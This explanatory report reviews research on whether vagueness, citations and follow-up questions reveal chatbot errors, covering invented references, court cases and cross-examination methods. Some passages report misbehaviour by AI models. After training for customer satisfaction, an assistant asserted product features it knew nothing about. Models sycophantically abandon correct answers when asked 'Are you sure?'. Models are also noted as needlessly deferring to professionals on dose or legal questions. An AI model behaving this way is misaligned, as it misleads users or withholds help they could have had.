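Suppose a model assigns a probability of 100% to one year and a probability of *p* to a particular day in it. Naming the year scores 0.54. Naming the day scores *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, on average, which is more than 0.54 only if *p* is above about 77%. If ChatGPT was picking days of 1958 at random for Bils, its average score was about −0.99.

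The same threshold applies when the year is also uncertain. If the year has a chance *q* of being right, naming it earns 0.54*q* − (1 − *q*), or 1.54*q* − 1. Naming the day is better if 2*p* is greater than 1.54*q*, that is, if *p*/*q* is above 77%. This ratio is the chance that the day is right given that the year is, because a right day implies a right year.

The table shows the score for each level of precision and the chance of being right above which an answer beats "I don't know".

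| Answer | Score if right | Chance needed to beat "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 1.00 | 50% |
| Month | 0.73 | 58% |
| Year | 0.54 | 65% |
| Decade | 0.36 | 74% |
| Century | 0.18 | 85% |

A model needs more confidence for it to be worth naming a century than a day, because a correct century gets little credit and a wrong one is penalized just as much. If a model followed this rule, a vague answer would show that it lacked the details but that what it did say was probably true.

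The thresholds depend on the penalty we choose for wrong answers. If wrong answers scored 0, a 54% chance of getting the day right would be enough to justify naming it when the year is certain. The penalty should be harsher when the answer is for a visa form than when it is for a pub quiz.

### Training models to retreat

Ellinger and Groh also tried to teach models this behavior. They sampled 20 answers to each question and looked for the most precise value on which at least 16 agreed. If the answers gave different days but at least 16 fell in the same year, they trained the model to answer with the year. If no value had that much agreement, they trained it to say "I don't know".

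After this training, Gemma 4 31B changed its date for the death of the film director David Lean from the incorrect 20 April 1991 to the correct April 1991. Ministral kept the exact date of Judy Garland's birth, which 19 of its 20 samples had given correctly. The table gives the average score on dates for four models. The middle column gives the score after cutting all of a model's dates to a single level of precision, which the researchers chose afterwards to give the best result. That level was the century for LFM2.5 and the year for the others.

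| Model | Usual answers | All dates cut to one level | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | −0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Ministral 3 3B | −0.24 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.03 | 0.30 | 0.16 |

Training improved every model's score on dates, but for Gemma, the largest model, cutting every date to the year worked better. On places, the three smaller models improved and Gemma got slightly worse. The improvement on places depended on the penalty for wrong answers. When wrong answers scored 0, training lowered all four models' scores.

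Simply asking the models to give a broader answer if they were unsure of the details helped much less. Accuracy on dates rose by at most seven percentage points, and Ministral's accuracy on places fell from 44% to 37%. Typing such a request into a chatbot may therefore not help much.

Training linked vagueness to confidence, even on other kinds of question. All four models gave vaguer answers more often on questions where the original model had been less confident, but the strength of the link varied widely. By one measure, low confidence multiplied the odds of a vaguer answer by 1.3 for LFM2.5 on SimpleQA and by 11 for Qwen on a set of GRANOLA questions.

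However, a model's confidence can be misplaced, and even a vague answer can be wrong. All 20 of Gemma's samples put the birth of the chemist Harold Urey in 1898, so the trained model answered "1898", but he was born in 1893.

Jiang and colleagues make answers vaguer by rewriting them. They sampled 100 answers to each SimpleQA question from Llama 3 8B and grouped the answers by meaning. Starting with the most common answer, they built larger and larger sets by adding the most similar alternatives. GPT-4o then wrote a single claim to cover each set. They used half of the questions to work out how large a set had to be to reach a given accuracy, and the other half to check the result. Accuracy rose as the claims became broader, and on the second half it was close to the targets. The method controls accuracy over many questions, so any single claim may still be false. For example, it broadened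 the birthplace of the singer Pepi Litman from "Kyiv" to a major cultural centre "in central or eastern Ukraine", which was also wrong.

Llama did badly when the researchers just told it to make a claim less specific. It tended to replace names with "someone" or "something", regardless of the confidence level requested. Even a version trained for the task sometimes produced nonsense. For example, it reduced Miguel Díaz's birthday to the year 1994 when asked to be fairly confident, but when asked for more confidence, it wrote that he was born "on a day that is not a typical or common birthdate".

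### Vague for other reasons

A model may also give a vague answer to a broad question, even when it knows the subject well. Someone who asks why the Roman Empire fell hasn't asked for details such as dates, so a general answer fits the request.

Sometimes the historical record is vague. Ellinger and Groh's reference data give only a year or a century for some ancient people, because nothing more precise is known. For such a person, "in the fifth century BC" may be the best answer available, and an exact birthday would be suspicious.

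Contested topics also produce vague answers. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured "weasel words", phrases such as "many experts say" that avoid a firm statement. These phrases can be hedged as well as vague, as in "studies suggest it may help in some cases". When asked for political opinions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet used weasel words in 36% of its answers and GPT-4o mini in 83%. GPT-4o mini used them in 91% of its answers to one set of questions about conspiracy theories. A model can know the arguments on both sides of a political question and still avoid choosing one.

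These percentages come from another model acting as judge, and people found the same judgment difficult. When human raters labelled weasel words and three other kinds of misleading language, their agreement was between 0.03 and 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. The AI judge agreed better with the majority of raters, but a single reader has only their own judgment. Vagueness is therefore not much use to readers as a sign that the model does not know, because they cannot reliably recognise it.

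Finally, a developer may train or instruct a model to be cautious about subjects such as drug doses or legal disputes. The model may then recommend seeing a professional even when it could have answered correctly. None of these studies measured how often caution or a broad question makes an answer vague, so the overall false-alarm rate for vagueness is unknown.

### Filler and firm claims

Long answers can also be vague because they pad a few facts with fluent generalities. Liang and colleagues call this "empty rhetoric" and studied it in a simulated shop, where an AI assistant advised customers on products. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Here, the training aimed for the customer's immediate satisfaction.

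In some scenarios, the assistant had no information about whether a product had the feature the customer wanted. Before the training, Llama 3 8B expressed uncertainty about the feature in 62.3% of these cases and claimed that the product had it in 20.9%. Afterwards, it expressed uncertainty in 9.7% and claimed the feature in 84.5%. Filler and weasel words also became more common, but unsupported claims increased more, so on the whole the training made the assistant more definite about what it did not know.

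The researchers also checked which kinds of language were associated with bad purchases. Before the training, weasel words were associated with slightly worse choices. After it, unsupported claims and misleading half-truths were associated with clearly worse choices, but weasel words and empty rhetoric had no detectable effect, so vagueness would have been a poor warning sign for customers.

That result shows that a model can learn to make a firm claim instead of admitting ignorance, which is the opposite of what a reader looking for vagueness expects. But it is limited evidence, because the models were small and are now old, the researchers had trained them specifically to please customers, and a poor purchase is not the same as a false statement.

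### Is precision a better warning?

If models so often invent details, users might do better to distrust precise answers, as some of the advice suggests. This makes some sense, because an exact date can never be more likely to be right than the year it contains. Whenever the date is right, the year is too. Ministral's dates show how large the difference can be.

But that compares two versions of the same answer, while a user has to compare answers to different questions. Models also give precise answers when they know the facts. With the larger PaLM 2, 49.5% of all answers were right at the finest level and 5.6% at a coarser one, so nine out of ten right answers were as precise as they could be. Even if all of its wrong answers were just as precise, a precise answer would have had a 48% chance of being wrong, compared with 45% for all its answers, so users could learn almost nothing from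 precision alone.

A precise answer doesn't show that the model knows, since these models named exact days and towns whether or not they had them right. If the question called for a detail and the subject is neither contested nor sensitive, a vague answer may well mean that the model lacks the detail. The answer can still be true, and "1958" would have been a better reply about Mark Bils than any of the dates ChatGPT gave. The evidence comes from older or fairly small models, and the leading assistants of 2026 may be more likely to give a vague answer when they lack a detail.

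For now, users can choose to rely on only the less specific part of an answer. When a chatbot gives an exact date or place, the year is more likely to be right than the day, and the country more likely than the town. Users who need only the year may not have to check the rest of the date.

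## What do missing, false or irrelevant citations reveal?

Much of the advice to users treats an answer with missing or false sources as suspect, but whether this helps depends on how the system produced the answer. A closed-book answer, which the model gives without looking anything up, often has no references even when it is right. If the user asks for references, the model generates them like the rest of the text. It can fill in authors, a title, a journal and page numbers whether or not the paper exists, just as it can give someone's birthday without having learned it.

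The links in a search-backed answer usually lead to pages that the system retrieved. But the model still writes the sentences next to the links, and a sentence can go beyond the page's content or contradict it. The main risk is therefore that the source doesn't support the claim, rather than that the source doesn't exist, which is the main risk when a model cites without searching.

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article about health misinformation, distinguishes three questions about a source: whether it exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose. A more basic question is whether the answer cites a source at all. Starting with that one, each check takes more work than the one before. A reader can see at a glance whether a source is cited, and a search will usually show whether it exists. Checking that it supports the claim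 requires reading it, and judging whether it is adequate requires some knowledge of the subject.

### Is there a source?

Some chatbots give sources only on request. In *Trust, truth and transparency* (2026), Sidhu, Selvamogan and Boddy asked nine chatbots six common questions about surgery in August 2025. They asked each question, such as "What are the risks of gallbladder removal?", once as written and once with "Please provide references" added at the end. Four of the nine (ChatGPT-5, Grok 3 and two versions of DeepSeek) gave no references unless asked. All nine gave some when asked, and ChatGPT-5 gave an average of 12 per answer.

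ChatGPT-5 presumably had the same knowledge of gallbladders in both conditions, so the references were missing because of how the researchers had asked. The choice of product also mattered, since ChatGPT-5 Think, a reasoning version of the same chatbot, gave more than ten references per answer without being asked for any.

Sidhu and colleagues did not check whether the answers were right, so their data give no hit rate or false-alarm rate for a missing reference. But if a product never cites anything unless asked, both rates are 100% for ordinary questions, and a missing reference does not help distinguish wrong answers from right ones. It may be more informative when a product nearly always cites. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, gave references in all but one of its answers to the plain questions. If such a product gives an answer without references, it may not have searched. Similarly,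 in an answer full of links, a sentence without one may rest on the model's training alone.

### Does the source exist?

Early chatbots often invented references. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments from 2023 to 2025 in which 19.9% to 91.4% of references were false, depending on the model and the date.

Newer models still invent references when they work from memory. For *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* (2026), Seifi and Seyfi tested GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 in March 2026 with search switched off. They asked each model for ten references, all from 2020 or later, on each of ten topics in neurocritical care (intensive care for conditions such as stroke and brain injury), and told it not to make any up. Two specialists who did not know which model had produced which list looked up all 300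 references. They found no publication for 85 (28.3%) and errors in details such as the title, authors or year in another 80.

The results also varied greatly by topic. All ten of Grok-4's references on pressure inside the skull were correct, but all ten on monitoring the brain with several instruments at once were faulty, including nine that were made up. Finding the first list correct would have given a user no reason to trust the second.

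*Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* (Bernstein, Bol and colleagues, 2026) tested the model with search available, as most users leave it. The researchers turned 70 treatment recommendations from American orthopaedic guidelines into questions, and five medical students each put all 70 to ChatGPT-5 in February and March 2026. The 350 answers contained 2,736 references. The researchers counted 7.1% of them as invented because the studies were missing from PubMed, the main index of medical research, so a few may have been real. They did not record when ChatGPT searched.

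ChatGPT invented papers much less often than it made mistakes about real ones. Only 49.3% of the references were correct in every detail, and only 28 of the 350 answers had a reference list with no errors. ChatGPT sometimes merged the titles of two similar studies, left out authors or got a digit of the PubMed number wrong. A reader who searches for such a reference may not find it and wrongly conclude that the model made up the study. References to famous studies with distinctive titles seemed to be more accurate.

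The table shows the rates of invented references in these three studies. Sidhu and colleagues also counted irrelevant references as invented, so their definition is a little broader.

| System | Study | Setting | Invented references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Seifi and Seyfi | Search off | 50% |
| GPT-5.3 | Seifi and Seyfi | Search off | 27% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Seifi and Seyfi | Search off | 8% |
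| ChatGPT-5 | Bernstein and colleagues | Search available | 7% |
| Grok 3 | Sidhu and colleagues | References requested | 34% |
| DeepSeek DeepThink | Sidhu and colleagues | References requested | 25% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Sidhu and colleagues | References requested | 10% |
| ChatGPT-5 | Sidhu and colleagues | References requested | 2% |
| Grok 4 | Sidhu and colleagues | References requested | 0% |

Grok 4 invented half of its references in one study and none in the other. In the second study it gave about 15 references per answer even when it wasn't asked for any, which suggests that it was searching and could copy real addresses. But the tasks also differed, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to search. Many web pages describe the symptoms of appendicitis, whereas few mention recent papers on a narrow specialty, and models tend to get rarely documented facts wrong.

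Seifi and Seyfi tested whether a missing identifier could reveal an invented reference without the reader looking it up. Most recent papers have a DOI, a permanent number that leads to the publication online, and medical papers usually have a PubMed number as well. The models gave neither for 54.1% of the invented references and 26.0% of the others. At those rates, a reference had about a 45% chance of being invented if it lacked an identifier and about a 20% chance if it had one. The clue did not work for DeepSeek-V3, which supplied an identifier for all eight of its invented references. Across all the models, three invented references had an identifier that the researchers scored as working.

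Names and titles are not much better clues. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) classifies 100 invented citations in papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading conference on AI. One credits an article on avatars to "John Smith and Jane Doe", which are suspicious because they are common placeholder names. Another lists four ordinary Chinese names and a technical title about event cameras, and nothing about it looks wrong.

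A well-known author's name doesn't show that a reference is real. Zhao and colleagues matched some authors in invented references to real researchers, who had on average 68.8% more publications than authors in comparable real references. A model is presumably more likely to put a name in an invented reference if that name appeared on many papers in its training data.

### What courts and journals let through

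Courts were already dealing with made-up citations by May 2023. In June, in the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000. Their brief cited at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database called *AI Hallucination Cases*, which lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material made up by AI. It held 1,455 cases in May 2026. By November it held more than 2,000, including more than 800 involving licensed lawyers, according to Hicks (2026) in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*.

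Some of these cases concern real sources that were misrepresented. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports an analysis by the company LawDistrict of 3,609 errors in filings. Of these, 53% were nonexistent cases, 26% were real cases that the filing misrepresented, and 20% were false quotations. The true share of misrepresented cases is probably higher, because an opposing lawyer can expose an invented case by searching for it but has to read a real one to see that it doesn't support the argument. Such counts also don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings contain correct AI-written citations.

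Having another AI tool review the text does not replace looking up the citations. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) describes a trademark case in which 14 of the 60 decisions cited in a brief did not exist. The lawyer said he had put the brief through three rounds of AI review, but he had never checked the citations himself. The judge entered a default judgment against his client.

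Scientific papers show the same trend. A team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University audited nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers and published the results in *The Lancet*. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that about one paper in 2,828 cited a nonexistent work in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Specialists in language models also cite works that don't exist. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found invented references in nearly 300 papers from three leading conferences on language technology in 2024 and 2025. Half of those papers came from the most recent conference.

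Estimates of the number of invented references vary widely. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares the Lancet audit, which identified 4,046 over more than three years, with Zhao and colleagues' estimate of 146,932 for 2025 alone. Zhao and colleagues covered preprints in many fields as well as journals, but this explains only part of the difference. For PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles, they estimate 8,140 in August 2025 alone, twice the Lancet audit's total.

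Topaz and colleagues tried to identify each invented reference, using AI to distinguish invented references from real ones with untidy formatting. Zhao and colleagues instead counted every reference whose title they could not find in several large databases. Some titles were untraceable before ChatGPT existed, so they used the earlier rate as a baseline and attributed the increase since then to language models. Anything else that made titles harder to trace after 2022 would inflate their estimate. They regard it as a lower bound because they did not count references that combined a real title with other false details. Both audits found a sharp increase in invented references, but how many there are remains uncertain.

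The rates in both audits are also far lower than those in the tests of chatbots. Zhao and colleagues estimate that in August 2025, 0.27% of the references in PubMed Central were invented. Researchers write many references without AI and remove some of the false ones, so these rates don't measure how often chatbots invent sources. In the audits, few papers consisted mostly of untraceable references, and far more had one or two among many real ones. This is probably because models mix real and invented references and authors check only some of them. If one of 20 references is invented, a reader who checks two at random has a 10% chance of finding it.

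Peer review removed few invented references. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology preprints that contained untraceable references and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions. A search for a title can therefore return results even when the source does not exist, because someone else has already cited it.

A version of this happened in *Mata v. Avianca*, where the judge attached one of the invented decisions, "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", to his own opinion as an appendix. Westlaw and Lexis, the two main databases of American law, then loaded the full text of the fake decision, including links to other fake cases, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Both companies removed the text within days. The case is a good reason to open the source itself, since a title in a search result doesn't prove that the source exists.

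### Does the source say what is claimed?

A model can also cite a real work for a finding it doesn't contain. Suppose a chatbot writes that about half of ChatGPT-5's references support its medical claims, and cites Bernstein and colleagues. The paper exists, and its abstract includes the figure 49.34%. But 49.34% is the share of references whose title, authors, journal, year, volume, pages and PubMed number were all correct. The researchers did not check whether the cited studies supported ChatGPT's claims, and they warn that the share of usable references could be lower.

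A chatbot could also make a subtler mistake with this paper, which gives an invention rate of 7.13% for ChatGPT-5 and quotes an earlier study that found 7.9% for the older ChatGPT-4o mini. It could cite these figures as proof that the newer model invents fewer references. Both figures would be right, but the researchers explicitly reject the comparison because the two studies used different questions and settings. A reader would have to reach the discussion section to learn this.

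Search-backed answers about the news often have problems with their sources. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested such answers for the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Broadcasters in 18 countries, 22 in all, assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. According to the accompanying BBC/EBU toolkit, there were more than 3,000 answers, collected in June and July 2025.

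beSpacific's *Largest Study of Its Kind Shows AI Assistants Misrepresent News Content* reproduces the main results. Serious sourcing problems, meaning missing, misleading or incorrect attributions, affected 31% of the answers, and 20% had major problems of accuracy. Altogether, 45% had at least one significant problem of some kind. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of its sourcing.

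The published percentages only set limits on how many answers were both badly sourced and inaccurate. At most 20% were, if every inaccurate answer was also badly sourced. At least 6% were, because 31% had serious sourcing problems and 20% were seriously inaccurate, which adds up to 51%, but only 45% had any significant problem. An answer with a serious sourcing problem therefore had between a 19% and a 65% chance of being seriously inaccurate, compared with 20% for all answers. On these figures, bad sourcing could be a strong warning sign of inaccuracy or no warning sign at all.

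In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave eight AI search tools 200 excerpts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. It chose excerpts for which a Google search returned the original among the first three results. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, the tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Perplexity was wrong on 37% of its queries and Grok 3 on 94%. DeepSeek credited 115 of the 200 excerpts to the wrong source.

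Some of the links were also false. Of Grok 3's 200 citations, 154 led to error pages, and it often made up an address even when it had identified the article correctly. So a search tool can fail the second check too. But few people use a chatbot to find the source of a paragraph they already have. Some publishers also blocked the tools from reading their sites. Grok 3 was a test version at the time, and all eight tools have changed since.

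In medicine, the SourceCheckup project tested whether the sources that models cite support the statements in their answers. *When fluency outpaces provenance* summarises the project's finding that working links did not guarantee that the sources fully supported the answer, even when the system had retrieved documents before answering.

CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* covers another medical study, an audit in *BMJ Open*. In February 2025, researchers put 50 health questions to each of five chatbots and asked for scientific references. Experts rated 49.6% of the 250 answers as problematic. The references had a median completeness of 40%, and no chatbot produced a fully accurate list. Completeness refers to details such as a reference's authors and journal, so the 40% figure does not show how many sources supported the text. The researchers designed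 the questions to draw out misinformation, so ordinary questions would probably get better answers.

Legal research tools search real case law, but they also make mistakes. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article in which Varun Magesh and colleagues found hallucinations 17% to 33% of the time. A tool can find a real decision and still describe it wrongly.

In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang of Stanford University found that answers people rated as more useful tended to contain more unsupported statements. This is plausible, because a system that stays close to the wording of its sources makes few unsupported claims but often leaves the user's question half answered. Combining the sources makes the answer more useful, but also makes the system more likely to add something that none of them contains. The search tools of early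 2023 were primitive, however, and the pattern may not hold for current ones.

### Is it a good source?

Sources that pass the first three checks can still be poor. In a study by Sidhu and colleagues, three clinicians rated the quality of each real source from 1 to 5, and their ratings agreed closely. ChatGPT-5 came last with an average of 2.39, because more than half of its references were to health websites, news and blogs. It cited Wikipedia 11 times in six answers. ChatGPT-5 Think averaged 4.49 on the same questions, and nearly half of its references were to journal articles.

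Grok 3 and the two DeepSeek versions invented the most references, but the real sources they cited scored between 4.28 and 4.37 on this check, far above ChatGPT-5's. One explanation is that a model answering from memory mostly cites famous journals and institutions, whereas a search also turns up blogs. If so, the model's invented references will carry the same famous names. Sidhu and colleagues, for example, found made-up web addresses attributed to the Mayo Clinic, a well-known American hospital. A list of only prestigious sources may therefore deserve more checking than one that includes some mediocre websites.

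A source's quality also depends on what the reader needs it for. Wikipedia may be good enough for looking up the symptoms of appendicitis but not for deciding on cancer treatment. In law, a real, relevant decision can be worthless as a source because a higher court has since overturned it. Hicks describes research on AI-written briefs in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside. Reading the decision would not reveal this, so lawyers use a citator, a separate tool that tracks what later courts have done with each case.

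This check has no general failure rate because what counts as a good source depends on the purpose. Sidhu and colleagues did not test whether answers based on better sources were more accurate.

### Are answers with faulty references more often wrong?

Most of these studies measure how often references fail, but not whether a failed reference indicates a wrong answer. Singh and Chandrasekhar (2026) measured both in *Accuracy Is Not Enough*. In August 2025, they asked GPT-5 to answer 203 multiple-choice questions from an American examination for trainee orthopaedic surgeons, with brief reasoning and one supporting reference for each. GPT-5 got 159 right and 44 wrong.

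A reviewer then checked the references for all 44 wrong answers and for 44 randomly chosen right ones, without knowing which answers were right. The reviewer called a reference faulty if nobody could find it, if it was about something else, or if it did not directly support the model's claim. Of the 44 wrong answers, 22 had a faulty reference (a hit rate of 50%), as did 7 of the 44 right ones (a false-alarm rate of 15.9%).

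The sample contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, but most of GPT-5's answers were right. To correct for this, the table applies the false-alarm rate to all 159 right answers.

| Reference | Wrong answers | Right answers (estimated) | Chance that the answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 22 | 25 | 47% |
| Real and supports the claim | 22 | 134 | 14% |

About 22% of answers were wrong overall. Answers with a faulty reference were about twice as likely as average to be wrong, and those with a sound reference were about a third less likely. Checking references gave an AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.56 for the wording of answers in Sadi and colleagues' test of hedges. The tasks and models differed too much for a strict comparison, but checking references seems to be a better way to spot wrong answers than looking for words like "probably".

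With only 44 answers in each group, the hit rate could reasonably be anywhere from 36% to 64%, and the false-alarm rate from 8% to 29%. One person did all the checking. GPT-5 answered each multiple-choice question only once, so some correct answers may have been lucky guesses. The study counts invented sources together with real sources that did not support the claim, so it doesn't show which of the two is the stronger warning.

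Answers with a faulty reference were still slightly more likely to be right than wrong. This makes sense for closed-book answers, because a model can learn a fact from hundreds of texts without learning the details of any one of them. People also often remember a fact but forget where they read it. An invented source is therefore good evidence that the model can't recall a source, but weaker evidence that it doesn't know the fact.

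In this test, readers couldn't tell whether an answer was right from the presence of a reference, because GPT-5 gave one with every answer, as the prompt required. Only looking up the references helped to tell right answers from wrong ones, and the reviewer needed help from a hospital library with some of the textbooks.

Half of the wrong answers had a real reference that supported what GPT-5 claimed. A source can be out of date, support a true statement that doesn't answer the question, or support one step of an argument that goes wrong at another. A reader who confirms that a source supports one sentence has therefore verified only that sentence. To rely on the whole answer, the reader also has to check that the source supports its conclusion.

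## What does a follow-up question reveal?

Asking a follow-up question takes a few seconds, while checking references is slow. Users who ask one hope that a model with no real knowledge of a subject will soon contradict itself or back down, as a bluffing person might. The result depends largely on what they ask. If a chatbot has written that the Greek god of marriage is Hera, a user can ask for more detail, such as what Hera did at weddings. The user can also ask an indirect question, whose answer has to fit the first one, such as which other gods the Greeks associated with marriage. Other options are to ask the model to check its work or to challenge it with "Are you sure?"

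A poor reply to a follow-up question can have three causes. The model may not know the subject. It may know the subject but give in because the user seems to disagree. Or the conversation may have misled it, for example because it built on its own earlier mistakes. Users want to detect the first cause, so a good follow-up question should put as little pressure on the model and add as little length to the conversation as possible.

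### Cross-examination

A lawyer who doubts a witness asks about related matters until two answers conflict. Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023), in *LM vs LM*, applied this method to language models. One model, the examinee, makes a claim, and another, the examiner, questions it. The two can be the same model with different instructions, so the examiner does not have to know more than the examinee. The examination has three stages:

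1. The researchers give the examiner the claim and ask it for questions that would test it. They pass these to the examinee one at a time.
2. The examiner reads the answers and can ask further questions, for at most five rounds.
3. The examiner declares the claim correct or incorrect. If it gives no clear verdict, as happened in 9% to 15% of cases, the researchers count the claim as rejected.

An examination took six or seven questions on average. Cohen and colleagues read 96 examinations and found that the examiner's questions often covered the same fact in different words. Some questions were about things that had to be true if the claim was true. For the claim that Ben Affleck directed *The Town*, one question was whether he was known for directing any films. Sometimes the questions split a claim into parts. For the claim that Edmund is the second oldest of the Pevensie children in the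 Narnia books, they covered the children's birth order and ages.

In the most accurate version, the examiner questioned the examinee about each claim three times and went with the majority verdict. With ChatGPT in both roles, the examiner rejected 80.8% of the wrong answers to trivia questions from TriviaQA, and 84.5% of the answers it rejected were wrong. Since ChatGPT had answered 77.2% of the questions correctly, these figures imply that the examiner rejected only about 4% of the right answers. On PopQA, where ChatGPT answered only 45.6% of the questions correctly, the examiner rejected a similar share of the wrong answers (84.0%) but, by the same calculation, about 15% of the right ones.

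Cross-examination fails when a model's false answers agree with each other. One examinee claimed that an octahedron has eight corners. When the examiner asked how many it has, the examinee repeated the number and added that three edges meet at each corner. An octahedron has six corners, with four edges meeting at each, but the examinee's answers were consistent because both describe a cube. In about 80% of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim, the examinee had given at least one wrong answer during the questioning.

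A contradiction can also be misleading. In the paper's example about Hera, the examiner rejected the claim after the model, when questioned, named Hymenaeus as the god of marriage and confirmed that Hera was the goddess of marriage. But many readers would accept Hera as an answer, so the contradiction came partly from the ambiguity of "god".

Some of the examiner's success may come from its own knowledge. It can reject a claim because it has the right answer, whereas a user who doesn't know the subject can only notice that answers conflict. The models are also from 2023, and current ones may make fewer such errors or keep their errors more consistent.

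### Asking who wrote a reference

Indirect questions are a good way to test for invented references because a real paper has a definite list of authors. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) asked each of six models for 1,000 titles on computer science topics and searched the web to see whether each title existed. They then asked the model that had produced each title, in three separate conversations, who wrote the work, and had the model estimate how much the author lists overlapped.

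The idea comes from police interviews, in which detectives question witnesses separately and ask open questions. The conversations with the model must also be separate, because a model that can see its earlier list can repeat it. In one example, the researchers asked who wrote "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey". The model gave four names in one conversation and three in another, with no name in common.

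For GPT-4, the overlap between the author lists separated real titles from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.878. Asking directly whether the reference exists did about as well. The researchers asked this ten times, and the share of "yes" answers gave an AUROC of 0.887. Asking about authors worked better than asking directly for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, and combining the two methods worked best for every model. Neither method was effective with the smaller Llama 2 models.

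The indirect question fails to expose an invented title when the title suggests a likely author. GPT-4 invented a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*. In all three conversations it attributed the book to Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. A real title can also look invented if the model learned the title but not who wrote it.

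Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that a publication index is better for catching invented references. Their result matters more for claims that are hard to look up. It suggests that a model often has some information about whether it is inventing something, and that a well-chosen question can reveal it.

### Asking for more detail

Many users who doubt an answer ask the chatbot to expand on it. The best recent evidence on this comes from *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), which tested models released in late 2025 in three-turn conversations about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. After each answer, another model played the user and wrote a natural follow-up question. The researchers told the tested model to cite a source for every factual claim, and an automated judge then looked for each source and read it.

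The judge counted a claim as a hallucination if the source did not exist as cited or did not fully support the claim. By this strict standard, 60.0% of Claude Opus 4.5's claims were hallucinations without search, and 30.2% were with search. For programming, the figures count whole responses rather than claims. In law, research and medicine, the rate rose from turn to turn.

Further detail is therefore more likely to be wrong than the answer it expands on. But Fan and colleagues did not test whether models that invent details in a second answer are more likely to have been wrong in the first. A model can correctly name the winner of a battle and still invent the number of horses. Fluent detail, like an exact date, does not show that the first answer was right.

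When asked for details, a model occasionally admits that it does not know. In a separate test with short questions, Fan and colleagues asked for particulars, such as an artwork's dimensions, about artworks and papers that were either obscure but real or invented by the researchers. The models declined to answer more often when the item was invented and tended to guess when it was real. This fits the earlier finding that a familiar name suppresses a model's default refusal. It may therefore help to ask about a doubtful name in a new conversation, because in the old one the model has already written about the name as if it were real.

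### Asking the model to check its work

Checking can correct a mistake when the model was capable of giving the right answer, but it is much less likely to supply knowledge the model lacks.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues give a clear example of the first case in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (2025). They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, which of two numbers was even, a task it did perfectly. Then they replaced its answer with the wrong one and let it revise the answer. It corrected 74.5% of these planted errors. Similarly, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) reports that when models were asked "Are you sure?", the reasoning they wrote in reply could raise their accuracy on some reasoning-heavy tasks, although they also gave up right answers.

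When a model lacks a fact, asking whether it is sure may not reveal the gap. Cohen and colleagues compared cross-examination with a single yes-or-no question about whether the model was sure its claim was correct. On TriviaQA, ChatGPT answered "no" for 17.9% of its wrong answers and about 1% of its right ones. A "no" was therefore good evidence of an error, but a "yes" was only weak evidence that the answer was right.

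A model may fail to find its own errors partly because it can see its first answer. Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma which of two latitudes belonged to a city, with questions meant to be hard enough that it would get about 75% right. Then they told it that it could change its answer. When Gemma could see its first answer, it never changed it unless an adviser disagreed, so without that disagreement it must have kept all its wrong answers too. When the researchers hid its first answer, it changed some answers even without advice.

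This tendency disappeared when the researchers told Gemma that the visible answer came from a different model. Gemma then changed its answer about equally often whether or not the first answer was visible. A user might therefore get a more useful check by pasting an answer into a new conversation and presenting it as someone else's. This is a reasonable extension of the experiment, but the researchers didn't show it, because they used only two-option questions.

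### "Are you sure?"

A bare challenge such as "Are you sure?" contains no information about the subject, but it can suggest that the user disagrees. Models often respond by agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy, which researchers call sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* found that "Are you sure?" made GPT-4 change 32% of its answers and Claude 1.3 change 86%. Switches from right to wrong were more common than the reverse. GPT-4's average confidence was 98.9% in both its first and second answers, so it was not simply correcting answers it had been unsure of.

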